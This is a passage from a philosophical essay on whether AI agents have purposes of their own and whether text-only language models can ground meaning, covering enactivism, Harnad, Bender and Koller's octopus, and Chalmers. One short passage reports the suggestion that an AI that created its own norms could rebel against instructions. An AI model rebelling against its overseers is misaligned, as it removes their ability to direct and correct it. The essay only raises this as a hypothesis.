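This is a good argument about intelligence, but it does not refute the enactivist's premises. Ma and Narayanan accept that the human in the example sets the goal, because they regard the ability to create new goals as a human trait and not a requirement for intelligence. They allow that an "uncaring computer algorithm" could be intelligent. An enactivist could agree and still deny that the algorithm has purposes of its own. Ma and Narayanan use "motivation" to mean a ranking of outcomes, while enactivists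 use it to mean that the outcomes matter to whoever pursues them.

They do disagree about survival. For an enactivist, a living thing's other goals all depend on survival, because it can't pursue anything once it dies. The agent on the server loses nothing if it misses its target. Ma and Narayanan also assume that computing power and energy cost it practically nothing, which removes the only need it might have had in the example.

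### Could training supply purposes?

Hearts have the function of pumping blood because hearts that pumped well helped earlier animals survive, even though no animal chose that function. Some philosophers think natural selection can also determine what a thought refers to. Training selects too, by changing a model's parameters in whatever direction reduces its errors. If natural selection can give a heart a function, perhaps training can give a model a purpose.

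Barandiaran and Almendros reply that the loss function, the measure of error that training reduces, is entirely external to the model's own operations. This reply is insufficient, since natural selection is also external to any individual animal.

Enactivists have a better reply, because they don't derive the bacterium's purposes from its evolutionary history. Sugar is good for the bacterium because of what the bacterium is doing now. A bacterium that chemists built from scratch would have no ancestors but would still starve without food. A trained model has the history but no present need. Training may well give parts of a model functions, as evolution did for the heart, but having a function isn't enough for tool use, since a heart doesn't use tools.

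Barandiaran and Almendros call language models "purpose-structured", because the models learned from text that people wrote for their own purposes, and "purpose-bound", because further training keeps their output within limits that make sense to people. But they deny that the models are purposeful. This would explain how an AI agent can measure an object, check the figure and try again, much as a careful person would, while having nothing at stake.

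### Does purpose require metabolism?

Some writers think that only living matter can have purposes. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) argues that a physical process counts as a computation only because an observer interprets it that way, so no purely computational process can produce norms of its own. Even if that is right, the argument applies only to the computation, not to the physical machine that runs it. If a computer ran a factory that made all its own replacement parts, the machinery would be maintaining itself, however an observer interpreted the computation.

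*Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) starts from idealism, the view that reality is fundamentally mental, and treats metabolism as the outward appearance of a living subject. A data center's electricity only keeps a calculation going. The paper points out that an organism starts to decay as soon as its metabolism stops, whereas a model's parameters can sit on a disk for years and still work. But bacterial spores can also survive for years with almost no metabolism, so this difference doesn't hold for all living things.

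Leading enactivists don't treat metabolism as necessary for autonomy. Thompson and Stapleton, in *Making sense of sense making* (2009), list the nervous system, the immune system and animal social groups as candidates for autonomy. These depend on living cells but don't build a boundary around themselves as a cell does. Thompson and Stapleton add that nothing in principle rules out other ways of being autonomous.

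Barandiaran and Almendros think that habits can also create norms. People maintain their habits by acting on them. These habits support one another and form an identity that the person then tries to preserve. Their example is a philosopher who struggles to get a paper about GPT right. The paper can go well or badly by the standards of someone who cares about being a good philosopher, even though the philosopher doesn't need it to survive.

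Enactivists need a source of purposes other than survival, such as habit, because people use many tools for purposes that have little to do with staying alive, like studying stars through a telescope. But if habits can be a source of purposes, a machine might have purposes too. In *The Problem of Meaning*, Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022) examine a proposal to build artificial agents with self-sustaining patterns of sensing and movement, which could provide values and norms. Today's language models are poor candidates because their parameters normally stay fixed during use, so acting on a "habit" doesn't strengthen or weaken it.

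### Machines that look after themselves

Many robot vacuum cleaners return to their chargers when their batteries run low. A bacterium also swims towards sugar, but it can use the sugar to build its own parts as well as for energy, while the vacuum cleaner gets only energy from its charger. *A Matter of Time* (2026) argues that an agent must produce the constraints through which it continues to act, meaning structures, such as a cell's membrane, that channel what happens inside it. On this view, lasting a long time or consuming energy is not enough. The paper notes that conventional machines still get their repairs and goals mostly from outside.

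For enactivists, then, having a body isn't enough. *Enactive artificial intelligence* (Froese and Ziemke, 2009) discusses the concern that even robots with bodies may lack some crucial feature of living things. Enactivism therefore differs from the view that human tool use depends on feeling and moving a body, a condition that a sufficiently sensitive robot might meet.

A robot that made and fitted its own parts would be a harder case. It would still need raw materials, but so do animals, and people can't make all of their own vitamins. The robot would be a counterexample to the claim that purposes require metabolism, but not to the broader claim that they require self-maintenance, because it would be maintaining itself. An enactivist could therefore accept it as a user of tools.

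Ma and Narayanan's money-making agent could become a similar case if it had to pay for its own server and would stop running when the money ran out. Its earnings would then be a little like the bacterium's sugar. An enactivist could object that the agent doesn't rebuild the server, and that anyone with a copy of its files could restart it. Ma and Narayanan argue that computers aren't embodied, because a program gives the same result on any suitable hardware. To an enactivist, this is also a reason to think the program has nothing to lose. But it would be strange if deleting the backup copies were enough to give the agent purposes, so the risk of ending can't be all that matters, and the agent would also have to produce itself.

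Barandiaran and Almendros suggest that the lack of such autonomy may be a safety feature. A system that created its own norms could still follow instructions, but it could also rebel.

### Do today's agents maintain themselves?

Barandiaran and Almendros judge language models by three conditions for agency that Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde proposed in 2009. An agent must produce or at least sustain itself as something distinct from its surroundings. Its norms must arise from that activity. It must also be the source of what it does. For example, a patient whom a nurse turns over in bed benefits from the movement but isn't the source of it.

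Language models clearly fail the first condition, because people build them and keep them running. It is hard to say what would even be sustaining itself, since the candidates include the parameters, the text passing through them and the hardware, which works the same way whatever it computes. Advocates of extended cognition face a similar problem in deciding where an AI agent ends. Di Paolo's *Extended Life* (2009) argues that extended mind theorists had ignored the question of what makes a thinker an individual, and that the answer depends on its autonomy. A bacterium builds its own boundary, so nobody has to choose one for it. If AI agents have no such boundary, that would explain why every attempt to draw one seems arbitrary.

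The other two conditions are less clear-cut. Barandiaran and Almendros concede that running a model in a loop, with tools and memory, makes it more of a source of its own behavior. They compare a model to the main character of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and recovers his agency through notes and photographs. By that reasoning, poor memory alone doesn't disqualify an AI agent that keeps notes.

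Their evidence that models lack norms is also out of date. They wrote that ChatGPT didn't notice its own mistakes unless someone asked, and took this as a sign that it lacked norms. The agent in OpenRUA wrote a program that watched for a drawer handle slipping out of the gripper, and the agent that designed an antenna traced a disappointing result to its own search method. Enactivists can answer that these were failures only by the standards of the people who wanted an open drawer and a working antenna. That answer is consistent, but it means that no performance, however skillful, could be evidence that an agent has norms of its own.

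### A dissenting enactivist

Tom Froese, who worked with Ziemke and Kiverstein on the papers above, thinks language models force enactivists to change their theory. In *Sense-Making Reconsidered*, he points out that enactivists long considered the kind of linguistic competence these models now have impossible without a living being's perspective. Either the models are sense-makers without biological bodies, or such competence doesn't require sense-making.

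Froese calls the models a new, non-biological kind of sense-maker, with a form of embodiment that technology provides. He argues that separating competence from sense-making would undermine the claim that human thinking is bound up with lived experience.

Froese is right that a prediction failed. But the conclusion about human thinking doesn't follow so easily, because people may rely on lived experience to do what a machine does another way. A person and a calculator can both multiply, and nobody concludes that they do it the same way. Enactivists can therefore keep their account of people and give up the claim that machines could never match human results. They would then have to accept that an agent without purposes might use tools as effectively as one that has them.

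Macrine (2026) suggests why such a system might still seem to want things. Until recently, only living beings could communicate fluently and respond to what others said, so people's brains treat those signals as evidence of agency, even when they know better. Macrine presents this as a hypothesis. If it is right, the impression that an agent cares about its task is weak evidence that it does, though not evidence against it.

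### Whose purposes does the tool serve?

If an AI agent has no purposes of its own, its tools serve the purposes of people. But unlike a hammer, the agent can adjust a person's actions while serving that person's purposes. *Generative Midtended Cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2025) describes a smart racket that anticipates a tennis player's intentions and adjusts the player's movements during a stroke. The player may feel in full control and not fully notice the changes. Both the player and the racket shape the stroke, though only the player wants to win the point.

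In October 2026, Cuffari, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran extended this idea to everyday use of language models (*Incorporating Machine-Others*). They argue that people incorporate the models in two ways, one of which resembles a blind person's use of a cane. Someone who often has Claude summarize 20 papers starts to plan their work around being able to do that. Incorporation here means a change in a person's habits, which is broader than a change in how the brain represents the body.

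The other way is linguistic. People pick up phrases from chatbots, as they do from friends, and eventually make them their own, whereas a cane doesn't change its owner's vocabulary. Cuffari and colleagues cite research on YouTube videos and talks which suggests that words ChatGPT favors have entered people's speech. The models' phrases came from human writing, so people are taking back an altered version of their own language.

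In a conversation between two people, both bring their own norms and either can change the other's. This is called "participatory sense-making". Cuffari and colleagues call a conversation with a language model "susceptive sense-making", because the human has to supply all of the meaning and is the only one with a stake in it. They expect this to take the human more work, even when the exchange feels easy. In one study they cite, early ChatGPT users had to find ways to stop it from answering before they had finished setting up their request. This problem may reflect the limits of the models at the time more than a permanent lack of autonomy.

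The account fits a chat better than it fits a robot agent. In OpenRUA, nobody interpreted the agent's output between the instruction and the scoring. If only people can be users, the users of the program that located the nut were researchers who hadn't asked for it and didn't help run it. A defender of extended cognition would say that the account misidentifies the user.

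## The view that words get their meaning through the senses

Some researchers argue that a system can understand words only if at least some of them connect to things it has sensed. On this view, a model that learned only from text understands nothing, however well it writes. The argument is older than the enactivists' doubt that an AI agent has purposes. Researchers have debated it for more than 30 years, and according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the field "remains deeply divided".

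### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990), Stevan Harnad asks the reader to imagine learning Chinese with only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Each unfamiliar symbol you look up leads only to more unfamiliar symbols. Harnad thinks this would be difficult for someone who already speaks another language. Codebreakers have deciphered ancient languages in a similar way, but they could draw on their first language and their knowledge of the world. Harnad thinks it would be impossible to learn Chinese as a first language from the dictionary, even with all of Chinese literature to read.

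Harnad argued against the theory that thinking consists of manipulating symbols by rules that depend only on the symbols' shapes. The philosopher John Searle had attacked the same theory in 1980 by imagining that he followed such rules to write perfect replies in Chinese without understanding a word. Harnad concluded that symbols of this kind have meaning only for the people who read them, like the words in a book. The symbol grounding problem is the question of how symbols could mean something to the system that uses them.

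Harnad's own solution starts with the senses. Seeing horses leaves picture-like traces, which let us tell one horse from another. From many of these traces we learn to detect the features that horses share and that mules and donkeys lack, and we attach the name "horse" to whatever has those features. If we learn "stripes" in the same way, someone can define "zebra" for us as a horse with stripes, and we can recognize a zebra the first time we see one. On this theory, people can talk about things they have never sensed, as long as they have learned enough words through the senses to define the rest.

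*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Harnad aimed the argument only at older AI systems built from explicit symbols and rules, whereas language models are neural networks. Harnad listed freedom from the grounding problem as a strength of neural networks. But this doesn't help a text-only model much, because the networks Harnad had in mind would learn from sensory images paired with names, and a text-only model gets no images.

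### How many words would be enough?

In 2008, Harnad's research group asked how many words a person would have to learn in some other way before a dictionary could teach them the rest (*How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?*). A tiny dictionary shows how to work this out:

| Word | Definition |
|---|---|
| hot | not cold |
| cold | not hot |
| light | what is in a fire |
| fire | hot light |
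| water | ice when it is hot |
| ice | cold water |
| steam | hot water |
| fog | cold steam |

Suppose you know grammatical words such as "not" and "when" but none of the eight words in the list. You can't learn any of the eight from the definitions alone, because every definition contains a word you don't know. If someone then teaches you "hot", "light" and "water" by showing you examples, you can work out "cold" (not hot), "fire" (hot light) and "steam" (hot water), and then "ice" (cold water) and "fog" (cold steam).

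Two words would not be enough, because the dictionary contains three separate circles: hot and cold, light and fire, and water and ice. Each word in a circle depends on the other, so if you know neither, you can't learn either. In any dictionary, a set of known words is enough if it includes at least one word from every circle of definitions. Here, you could take either word from each circle, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 smallest sets.

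The circles in a real dictionary overlap, which makes a smallest set very hard to find. Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues (2014), in *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries*, began by removing words that appear in no other word's definition. In the example, "fog" would go first and then "steam". The remaining words, which they call the kernel, can define everything they removed. They then searched the kernel for a smallest set.

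| Dictionary | Words analyzed | Kernel | Smallest set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 1,094 |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 1,396 |

In each dictionary, about 1.5% of the words or slightly fewer would be enough to define the rest. These figures are approximate because the analysis used only the first meaning of each word and ignored grammar and word order, and because the sets the computer found for the two larger dictionaries were only close to the smallest possible.

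The results show that a dictionary can't supply all of its own meanings, but not that the missing ones come from the senses, which Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues assume from the start. The smallest sets are a mixture, and don't consist mainly of words for things people can see and touch. More than half the words in each set came from the core, a large cluster within the kernel made up of common words that children tend to learn early. The core words in these sets were less concrete than core words in general, while the remaining words were more concrete than others of their type.

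A language model also learns from more than definitions. Ordinary text describes people boiling water, slipping on ice and complaining about fog, and each sentence rules out some interpretations of its words. Defenders of language models argue that with enough sentences, the pattern of relations among words comes to match the pattern of relations among things. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) examines this argument. Harnad would answer that the learner still needs to connect some words to something outside the text.

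Machine translation offers a partial test. By 2018, researchers had built systems that learned to translate between two languages from separate collections of text in each, without any translations. This suggests that patterns in text can take the place of a bilingual dictionary. But it bears only on the version of the puzzle that Harnad called difficult, in which the learner already has one language, and doesn't show how a first language gets its meaning.

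### The octopus and the bear

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, applied Harnad's problem to language models. They distinguish form, such as marks on a page, from meaning, which they define as the relation between an expression and the speaker's communicative intent. If someone says "Open the window!", the intent concerns a real window. Understanding an expression means working out the intent behind it. A model trained only to predict text receives expressions without the speakers' intents, so Bender and Koller conclude that it cannot learn how the two are related.

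They illustrate this with a story about two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is good at finding statistical patterns and eventually learns to predict how B will reply to A. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

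Small talk goes well, because a reply only has to sound like something B would write. Next, A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks what B thinks. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it couldn't build the catapult. But it has noticed that B often answers this kind of message with "Cool idea, great job!", so it sends that. A may be satisfied, but Bender and Koller say that A alone gave the reply its meaning.

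Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only a few sticks and asks for help making a weapon. To help, the octopus would have to connect the words to real objects and then reason about them. It can't, so A would have discovered the deception if she had survived.

Bender and Koller tried the last request on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. One of its answers was to punch the bear and run to the store. They also prompted GPT-2 five times with "Three plus five equals", and it never continued with "eight". They argued that the problem was beyond "any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text.

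### What the octopus didn't hear

That prediction was wrong. OpenAI's GPT-3, released the same year and also trained only on text, could reliably add two-digit numbers. Current models do far harder mathematics and give sensible advice about bears. This matters because Bender and Koller claimed both that a model's correct answers would lack meaning and that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test".

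One reason for the failure is that the octopus has much less to learn from than a language model. It overhears two people chatting, while a model's training text includes physics textbooks, knot-tying guides and accounts of bear attacks. Even the octopus might do better than it does in the story. *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* (2024), a set of teaching materials, asks students how the octopus could use the tides, which it can observe, to identify the words people use for them. It also asks whether constants such as π could play a similar role for an octopus that couldn't observe the tides. The number 3.14159 appears mostly in talk about circles, so it is a clue to what the surrounding words are about.

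Bender and Koller considered the objection that models are trained on a great deal of text. They answered that the amount makes no difference, because people constantly come up with new things to say and the octopus would have to memorize infinitely many replies. But a learner that finds a general rule doesn't have to memorize every case, just as someone who has learned to add can answer infinitely many questions about sums.

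They also point out that children don't learn language from form alone. Dutch children who chose to watch German television didn't pick up German from it, and toddlers learn a new word more easily when they and the speaker are attending to the same object. This is good evidence about children, but weaker evidence about a system that reads thousands of times more words than a child hears.

Bender and Koller could still reply that a model produces the right answer without recovering a communicative intent, which is how they define understanding. *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) rejects that separation, arguing that people use language to do things, such as inferring what others think, coordinating with them and persuading them, and that models now do these things too. On this account, a model that works out what a confused user is trying to ask has recovered an intent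 by any practical standard. Whether a model understands also depends on what "meaning" refers to. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that models may have one kind of meaning, a word's sense, even if they lack another, its reference to an object.

The strongest remaining part of the argument is that the octopus couldn't pick out a coconut from a row of objects. Neither could a text-only model, unless something first turned the objects into text. But this may be because they lack access to the objects, not because they lack understanding. A blindfolded person can't point to the coconut either, but still knows what a coconut is. That person has seen or held one before, though, and the dispute is about whether such past contact is necessary for understanding.

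The octopus argument also doesn't directly apply to most leading models. Bender and Koller exempt models trained on more than form, for example on pictures or on records of which utterances succeeded, and most leading models now learn from images and from people's ratings of their answers.

### What assertions can teach

Bender and Koller's second example is about the programming language Java. They argue that a model trained on all the Java code on the website GitHub couldn't learn to run programs, because its training data would include the programs but not what they do. One objection is that programmers also write tests. A file might set x to 3 and then assert that x equals 3, and a model trained on enough of these assertions might learn what the code does.

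Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, turned this objection into a mathematical question. Their imaginary learner can ask whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context. It may ask any finite number of these questions, and it always gets a true answer. From the answers, it must build a representation of each expression. It succeeds if the representations alone are enough to tell, in every context, which expressions have the same value.

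The learner can do this if each expression has the same value wherever it is valid. Merrill and colleagues call such a language strongly transparent. Sums of whole numbers are an example, because 2 + 6 is always 8. To represent 2 + 6, the learner goes through possible strings of symbols in a fixed order, shortest first, and checks whether each one equals 2 + 6. It stops at the first match, which is "8". Starting from 5 + 3, it also stops at "8", which shows that the two sums are equal. The method works for every strongly transparent language.

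Many expressions depend on context for their meaning. The value of x in a program depends on earlier lines, and "she" refers to different people in different sentences. Merrill and colleagues proved that the learner must fail on some families of languages with this feature. In their example, each program checks whether some number n is less than a hidden number M, which may be infinite. The learner has to find out whether "n < M" always has the same value as "True".

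Suppose the learner asks about n = 10, 100 and 1,000, and the two expressions match each time. M could be infinite, in which case they will always match. But M could also be 1,001, and then "n < M" is false when n is 1,001. The learner can ask about larger numbers, but after any finite number of questions, M could still be infinite or one more than the largest number tried.

The proof is sound, but it gives little support to the view that meaning requires senses. Running the program wouldn't help the learner, because the result for each n would be "true" or "false", which the assertions already revealed. Bender and Koller had said that learners were missing a view of what programs do. Here a learner fails with or without that view, because no finite set of observations can establish that something is true of every number.

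The learner's failure also depends on the numbers having no upper limit. If it only has to handle numbers up to a million, it can find what it needs to know about M in about 20 questions by halving the range each time. The theorem also allows no errors, a standard that people don't meet with their own language. Real text can contain more than assertions, such as a manual that states the value of M.

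Merrill and colleagues say that they prove nothing about natural languages. They expect a similar result to hold, however, because natural languages are more complicated than code. They also accept that if meaning is the link between a word and an object in the world, a system without grounding lacks that link in a direct sense. Their theorem concerns only whether such a system could behave as if it had the link.

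### What might text leave out?

Some other critics of text-only learning make claims that are easier to accept. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026), the cognitive scientist Brenden Lake and the psychologist Gregory Murphy argue that models trained on patterns in text come close to people's judgments of how similar two words are, but miss the perceptual content, goals and beliefs that words carry. A model might correctly judge that "lemon" is closer to "lime" than to "brick" without having anything like the taste that comes to a person's mind. This claim is about what human word meanings contain, and it would be compatible with a model grasping part of a word's meaning.

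In their 2022 essay *AI and the Limits of Language*, the philosopher Jacob Browning and the computer scientist Yann LeCun argued that most human and animal knowledge was never in words, and that language is a compressed way of passing on a small part of it between people who already share the rest. They concluded that a system trained on language alone would have only a shallow understanding, however long it trained. Unlike Bender and Koller, they allowed that it would understand something. Their view is harder to refute with a single success because it predicts gaps rather than total failure. But each time a text-only model learns something that seemed to require experience, language seems to leave out less.

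In his 1999 theory of perceptual symbols, the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou claimed that people's concepts re-use brain states from perception and action. On this theory, when you think about a dog, your brain partly recreates what it is like to see, hear and pet one. Barsalou argued against the idea that the brain turns these experiences into abstract symbols with no resemblance to what they stand for. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) describes one of his objections, the "transduction problem" of explaining how the brain could make that translation.

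If Barsalou is right, a text-only model can't have concepts like ours, because it has no sensory states to reuse. In *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 1)*, Trott reviews experiments on the broader idea that people simulate what they read about. After reading "He hammered the nail into the wall", people are quicker to confirm that the sentence mentioned a nail if they see a picture of a horizontal one. After "into the floor", they are quicker with a vertical nail. The sentences don't mention the nail's direction, so readers must have filled it in. Brain scans also support the idea. For example, the brain's foot area responds to "kick".

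The evidence is mixed. Several laboratories together tried and failed to repeat one well-known finding, and a search for signs that people simulate smells found none. Most of the studies also use concrete scenes, such as hammering nails, rather than abstract ideas such as justice.

A more serious question is whether simulation helps people understand or only accompanies understanding. To find out, researchers have to see what happens when simulation is disrupted. In one study, people with brain damage that affected movement made more errors in recognizing action verbs, while those with damage that affected vision made more errors with nouns for things people see. In another, people had more trouble remembering words for arm actions while tapping their hands, and words for leg actions while tapping their feet. In a third, magnetic stimulation of the brain's arm area led people to recognize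 arm words faster than leg words, and stimulation of the leg area had the opposite effect.

These results suggest that sensory and motor areas contribute something. However, the tasks required people to recognize or remember single words, not to understand what someone was telling them, so the evidence that people need simulation to understand language is weaker than the evidence that they simulate. Even if people do need it, another kind of system might understand in another way. Barsalou's theory explains human concepts, and showing that there can be no other kind would take a further argument.

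### Cheating or borrowing?

Harnad still holds that words need grounding in the senses, and has added an account of why language models do so well without it. In *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding* (December 2025), he distinguishes direct from indirect grounding. A person grounds a word directly by learning, through trial and error with correction, to do the right thing with the right kind of object. This requires acting as well as sensing. Once people have grounded a minimal set of perhaps 1,000 words this way, they can learn the rest indirectly from definitions.

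The source of a definition doesn't need any grounding of its own. You can learn from a dictionary that a zebra is a striped horse, even though the dictionary has no senses. Harnad concludes that a language model can likewise provide verbal grounding to a person or a suitable robot without having any itself. The model can't use the definition as a person does, because it never grounded the first 1,000 words.

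According to Harnad, models hold a conversation like a person by cheating. A machine passes the Turing test if its written replies are indistinguishable from a human's. Models pass, he says, by drawing on an enormous body of text written by people whose words were grounded, a possibility that Turing hadn't explicitly considered. Harnad thinks a fair test would require a robot that could also deal with the things it talks about as well as a human can.

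Harnad and the defenders of language models agree that human writing contains what people have learned through their senses, in a form that a model can recombine to say new things. They disagree about whether the model has acquired that knowledge or only imitates people who have it. The charge of "cheating" assumes that the model only imitates them. It does not imply that models will perform badly, since Harnad wrote in 1990 that grounding is strictly a problem for explaining minds, not for building useful machines.

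Floridi, Jia and Tohmé reach a similar conclusion in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025), published the same month. They argue that models circumvent the symbol grounding problem rather than solve it, because they use text that people have already grounded. People have direct experience of the world as well as books about it, whereas a model has only the text. It learns that people say "Paris is the capital of France" without learning that this is true.

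One reply is that most people who know this fact have never been to Paris and also learned it from others. Some theories of reference allow a name to pass from speaker to speaker in this way. Floridi and colleagues accept that people learn from testimony, but they think it works because people have grounded other words through perception, action and social life. Their position therefore depends on the claim that every thinker must start from experience, which the Paris example doesn't establish.

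They offer false statements by models, known as hallucinations, as further evidence. In their framework, a model's answer is sound if everything it states is something a well-informed person could conclude from reliable sources:

what the answer states ⊆ what a person could conclude from the sources

The symbol ⊆ means that everything on the left is also on the right. Floridi and colleagues argue that models will inevitably break this rule at times, because they can't check whether a likely statement is true. But the rule measures agreement with a chosen set of sources, not contact with the world. One of their examples is a customer service chatbot for the payments company Klarna that answered a question about programming. They count the answer as a failure even if it was correct, because the company's documents didn't cover programming, and a person with perfect eyesight could fail in the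 same way.

Agents that use instruments are a harder case for this view. Floridi and colleagues say that results from tools are simply more content for the model to process. That fits a web search, which returns what people wrote, but not a reading from a depth camera. Nobody had written down the distance to the nut before the agent in OpenRUA measured it. People designed the camera and chose the units, but the number came from measuring the nut, not from a person's observation of it.

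Floridi and colleagues make a similar point about robots, which they say process digital representations of sensor data and lack the experience that people have. Searle had said the same about adding cameras to the Chinese room. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) summarizes him as saying that the cameras would supply "just more Chinese". But the human brain also works on signals from the senses and never touches the objects themselves. If what robots lack is conscious experience, better sensors might not supply it, and the objection is no longer about where their information comes from. Harnad's position is easier to test, because he requires a machine to learn from its own successes and mistakes with real things until it can handle them and talk about them as well as a person can.

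## The view that thought and reference do not require senses

The case against text-only models often has two premises. The models have no senses, and genuine thought requires senses. Chalmers thinks the second premise is false. He doesn't argue that language models think, and he leaves aside other objections to the idea, such as that the models aren't conscious. His target is the sense-thought thesis:

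Thinking requires having had the capacity to sense.

The words "having had" allow for someone who loses every sense and goes on thinking. The thesis also covers all possible thinkers, not just people. Chalmers accepts that a person born with no senses, not even a sense of their own body, would very likely never learn to think. Helen Keller could touch, smell and taste, and she wasn't born deaf or blind, so she is not a counterexample.

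### The floating man

In the eleventh century, the philosopher Avicenna imagined a man who comes into existence fully grown, floating in still air, with his eyes covered and his limbs spread so that they don't touch. He claimed that this man would be certain of his own existence but know nothing of his body or of anything outside him. On a common reading, Avicenna wanted to show that the self is distinct from the body, but the story also suggests that someone can think while sensing nothing.

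The floating man still has eyes, and he might feel the position of his arms or picture things in his mind. Chalmers therefore replaces him with a "pure thinker", which has never been able to sense and has no mental imagery. One could imagine an AI system with no inputs judging that one plus one is two, and then proving that there are infinitely many prime numbers.

Chalmers argues that pure thinkers are possible because we can conceive of one without noticing any contradiction. He holds that anything we can conceive of in this way is possible unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise, and he finds no such reason here. He therefore concludes that the sense-thought thesis is false.

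The most serious objection to this argument is that thinking might have a hidden essence. People could once imagine water that wasn't H₂O, but chemists found that water is H₂O, so anything else would only resemble it. Scientists might likewise discover that all thinking consists of some process that requires senses. A pure thinker would then be doing something else, which Chalmers calls "schminking". He doubts that our concept of thinking is so closely tied to how humans work, and says that an AI system that schminked would be on a par with a person who thinks.

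He also considers five theories that might reveal such an essence, but only their strong versions, which apply to all thinking, would rule out a pure thinker.

- **Concept empiricism** holds that concepts consist partly of sensory experience or representation. This is plausible for "red" but much less so for "two". Chalmers reads the research as favoring non-sensory representations in mathematics. Even Barsalou, who defends the strong version for people, allows that AI systems might have concepts of another kind.
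- **Externalism** holds that what someone thinks depends partly on their surroundings. That is plausible for thoughts about water, but not for the thought that two plus two is four.
- **The extended mind thesis** is no obstacle, because the parity argument that Clark and Chalmers gave for it assumes that some thinking takes place entirely inside the head.
- **The embodied and enactive theses**, about bodily processes and movement, are much more plausible in their weak versions, according to recent reviews that Chalmers cites.

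The list leaves out the enactivist claim that only a self-maintaining being can have a mind. That claim would rule out many pure thinkers because nothing matters to them, rather than because they lack senses.

Conceivability is also weak evidence. Someone who has never seen the proof that there are infinitely many primes can apparently conceive of a mathematician finding the largest one, which is impossible. We understand thinking much less well than prime numbers, so we might easily miss a contradiction in the idea of thought without senses. Chalmers admits that his arguments are "far from conclusive", but his opponents still have to explain why a being would need eyes or ears to prove a theorem about primes.

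### What a pure thinker would miss

A pure thinker could have the concepts of object, cause, law and truth, and could think that something causes its thoughts. If it could observe its own thoughts, it might even develop a small science of their patterns.

Chalmers concedes that a pure thinker, which has no senses, could not fully grasp "red", "painful" or "loud". He compares it to Mary, a scientist in a well-known thought experiment who knows every physical fact about color but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. It would also lack full concepts of dancing and singing. It could learn the mathematics of space, but perhaps not the concept that people get from seeing and moving through it. It also could not think about Barack Obama in particular, because nothing connects it to him. It would know mostly structure, meaning how things relate to one another but not what they are like.

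Chalmers then imagines a pure thinker/talker, a being that can also read and write but has no other senses. If it received enough sentences about Obama, it could start to think about him, as people do about politicians they know only from newspapers. It still wouldn't fully grasp red or pain. The pure thinker/talker is the closest match to a text-only model, if such a model thinks at all. So in Chalmers's view, the lack of senses limits what a model could understand but doesn't rule out all understanding.

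The limit may be less firm than it looks. Software can write out an image file as text, and a powerful text-only model might process that text much as a multimodal model processes the image. It would be odd if such a small difference in format determined which model could have the full concept of red. Chalmers does not settle the question, but he leans towards saying that the text-only model might also be sensing when it processes such text.

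### Borrowing reference from other speakers

The claim that a being could think about Obama after only reading about him relies on a theory of reference that Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed in the 1970s. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) apply that theory to language models in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*.

They ask the reader to imagine ants at a picnic whose tracks happen to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a logic student, Luke, who texts the same words to a friend. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved the result.

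Luke has no experience of Peano, so experience doesn't explain the difference. He has read only one sentence about Peano, which was false, and the description he has in mind fits Gödel better. His word "Peano" still refers to Peano because he picked it up from people whose use of it goes back, through other speakers, to Peano. Similarly, someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can still say something false by calling an elm a beech.

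Putnam's best-known example is Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Before anyone on either planet knows any chemistry, the two populations believe the same things about what they call "water". But the word refers to H₂O here and XYZ there, because that is the liquid each population has been talking about.

If reference works like this, a language model's words might refer too. The model learned from strings of symbols, but people had already used those strings to talk about things. The model doesn't need access to that history, just as Luke doesn't need to know who Peano was.

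Mandelkern and Linzen think that whether a model's words refer then depends on whether the model belongs to the community of speakers, which they don't claim to settle. Against the objection that a speaker must intend to refer, they argue that a speaker needs at most an implicit intention to use words as others do, since a child refers successfully without thinking about reference. They leave open whether models have even that implicit intention.

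A language model's output may have meaning even if the model belongs to no community of speakers. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) compares models to copiers. A photocopied letter about Shakespeare is still about Shakespeare, although the copier belongs to no such community. A program that chose each word by looking at the previous 1,000 would mostly copy whole passages and preserve their meaning. A program that picked single words at random according to how common they are would also copy real words, but any sentence it produced would be an accident, like sand dunes blown into the shape of a sentence. A language model is somewhere between these two programs.

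Mandelkern and Linzen end with the imagined case of Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that shows text and sends replies from his brainwaves. He eventually writes messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most people would presumably accept that his words refer. The example shows that someone can refer to things without ordinary senses, but it doesn't show that a language model is like Izzy. He has a human brain and apparently wants to get out, which may be why we readily treat him as a speaker.

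### Meaning from relations among concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that critics of text-only models put too much weight on reference. "Justice" has meaning but no object to point to, and "perpetual motion machine" has meaning even though no such machine could exist. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, but people once took them for two different things.

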